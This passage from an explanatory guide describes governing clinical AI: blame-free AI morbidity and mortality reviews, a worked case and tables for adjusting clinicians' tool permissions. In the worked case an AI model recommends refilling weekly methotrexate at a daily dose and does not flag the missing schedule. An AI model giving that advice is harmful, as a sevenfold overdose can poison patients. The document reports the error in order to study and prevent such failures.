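Checks like these will turn up individual failures that someone has to explain. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff discuss a death or complication to learn from it rather than to punish anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes such conferences for clinical AI. One of its example cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. A patient who takes the weekly dose every day gets seven times the intended amount, which can be fatal.

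**Detection.** A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis joins a new primary care practice. Her outside records list methotrexate 10 mg but not how often she takes it. She asks for a refill of 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. The physician consults an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recommends refilling the prescription at the daily dose and doing blood tests in six weeks. A clinician reports the daily dosing as an error.

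The clinician fills in a short intake form with the setting, the user's role, what the AI received, what it produced and what a safe answer would have been. In this case, the AI should have recognised daily methotrexate as a dangerous error and told the physician to verify the schedule before refilling.

Investigators preserve the input, the output, the software version, the screen as the physician saw it, and the logs. They also establish whether the hospital had approved the tool for this use. If the logs are missing, they continue the review and record the absence as a weakness in governance.

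**Review.** A group that can include clinicians, informatics and safety staff, and a pharmacist classifies the failure in four parts:

| Part | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | An incomplete medication history and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The AI accepted the bottle's wrong instruction and did not recognise a well-known hazard |
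| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | A harmful recommendation, which could poison the patient if the physician accepted it |
| Corrective action: what should change | A fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, a step to verify outside records, and pharmacist review of high-risk refills |

**Following up.** Each corrective action gets an owner, a deadline and a later check that it worked.

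The fixed rule is the most important correction because it stops every daily methotrexate prescription for arthritis without depending on the model detecting a problem. Mui and colleagues had instructed the model to name any missing information and explain how it would change the advice, but it still failed to flag the missing schedule.

They call this kind of review blame-free "but not accountability-free". The group looks for where the risk entered, whether in the data, the model, the screen, the user's reading of it or the hospital's controls. In the insulin case, the group would identify the missing kidney result and the 60 reviews an hour as well as the consultant's approval. They want the group to be independent of the vendor and the AI's developers, to report to the hospital's safety committee, and to have authority to assign corrections. In the United States, the law can keep the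 group's discussions confidential if the hospital sets the group up within a qualifying patient safety system, but this doesn't protect the patient's original medical record.

Nobody has yet tested whether such reviews prevent errors. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across the five example cases, but both had helped write the proposal. The examples also end with the AI's output, so they don't test the harder task of explaining why a clinician accepted it. The intake form lacks a field for what the user did, although the proposal's text recommends recording this. A hospital should add that field, along with the user's grade, the reviewer's name and the time the review took.

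The framework covers tools that clinicians and care teams use, but not patients' own use of consumer chatbots. A clinic should still include any app it supplies to patients, because it chose the app and set the dosing plans.

### When to change permissions

A review or an audit sometimes shows that the role table itself is wrong. A hospital could agree on responses like these before launch:

| What the hospital finds | Change to the role table |
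|---|---|
| Trainees as a group stop too few unsafe test cases | They phone a consultant before any dose change until they pass a new round of tests |
| One trainee repeatedly skips the recorded plan | That trainee uses the tool only with a senior present |
| The consultant on call misses two escalated calls in a month | Trainees stop using the tool at night until the cover is reliable |
| A patient's kidney function worsens or the test is overdue | The app makes no dose increases until a clinician has revised the plan |
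| Consultants use the assistant outside their specialty | The hospital restricts access, or names a specialist to review those cases |
| Trainees perform well over several rounds of tests | The department raises the limit below which they may act alone |

Poor results on 20 test cases in a single quarter shouldn't end access for every trainee, but one serious near miss can justify an immediate pause while the review group works out what happened.

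The hospital should also recheck permissions when the tool or medical guidance changes. In June 2026 the AMA proposed audits of insurers' AI review tools after any significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, along with a full annual review. The same triggers would suit a sepsis tool, because a new guideline can make a previously correct dose wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

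Permissions also need an end date. Trainees often move to a new department every few months, and one who learned to adjust noradrenaline in intensive care may next work on a ward where nobody can supervise its use. If the permission ends with the placement, the new department has to decide whether to grant it again.
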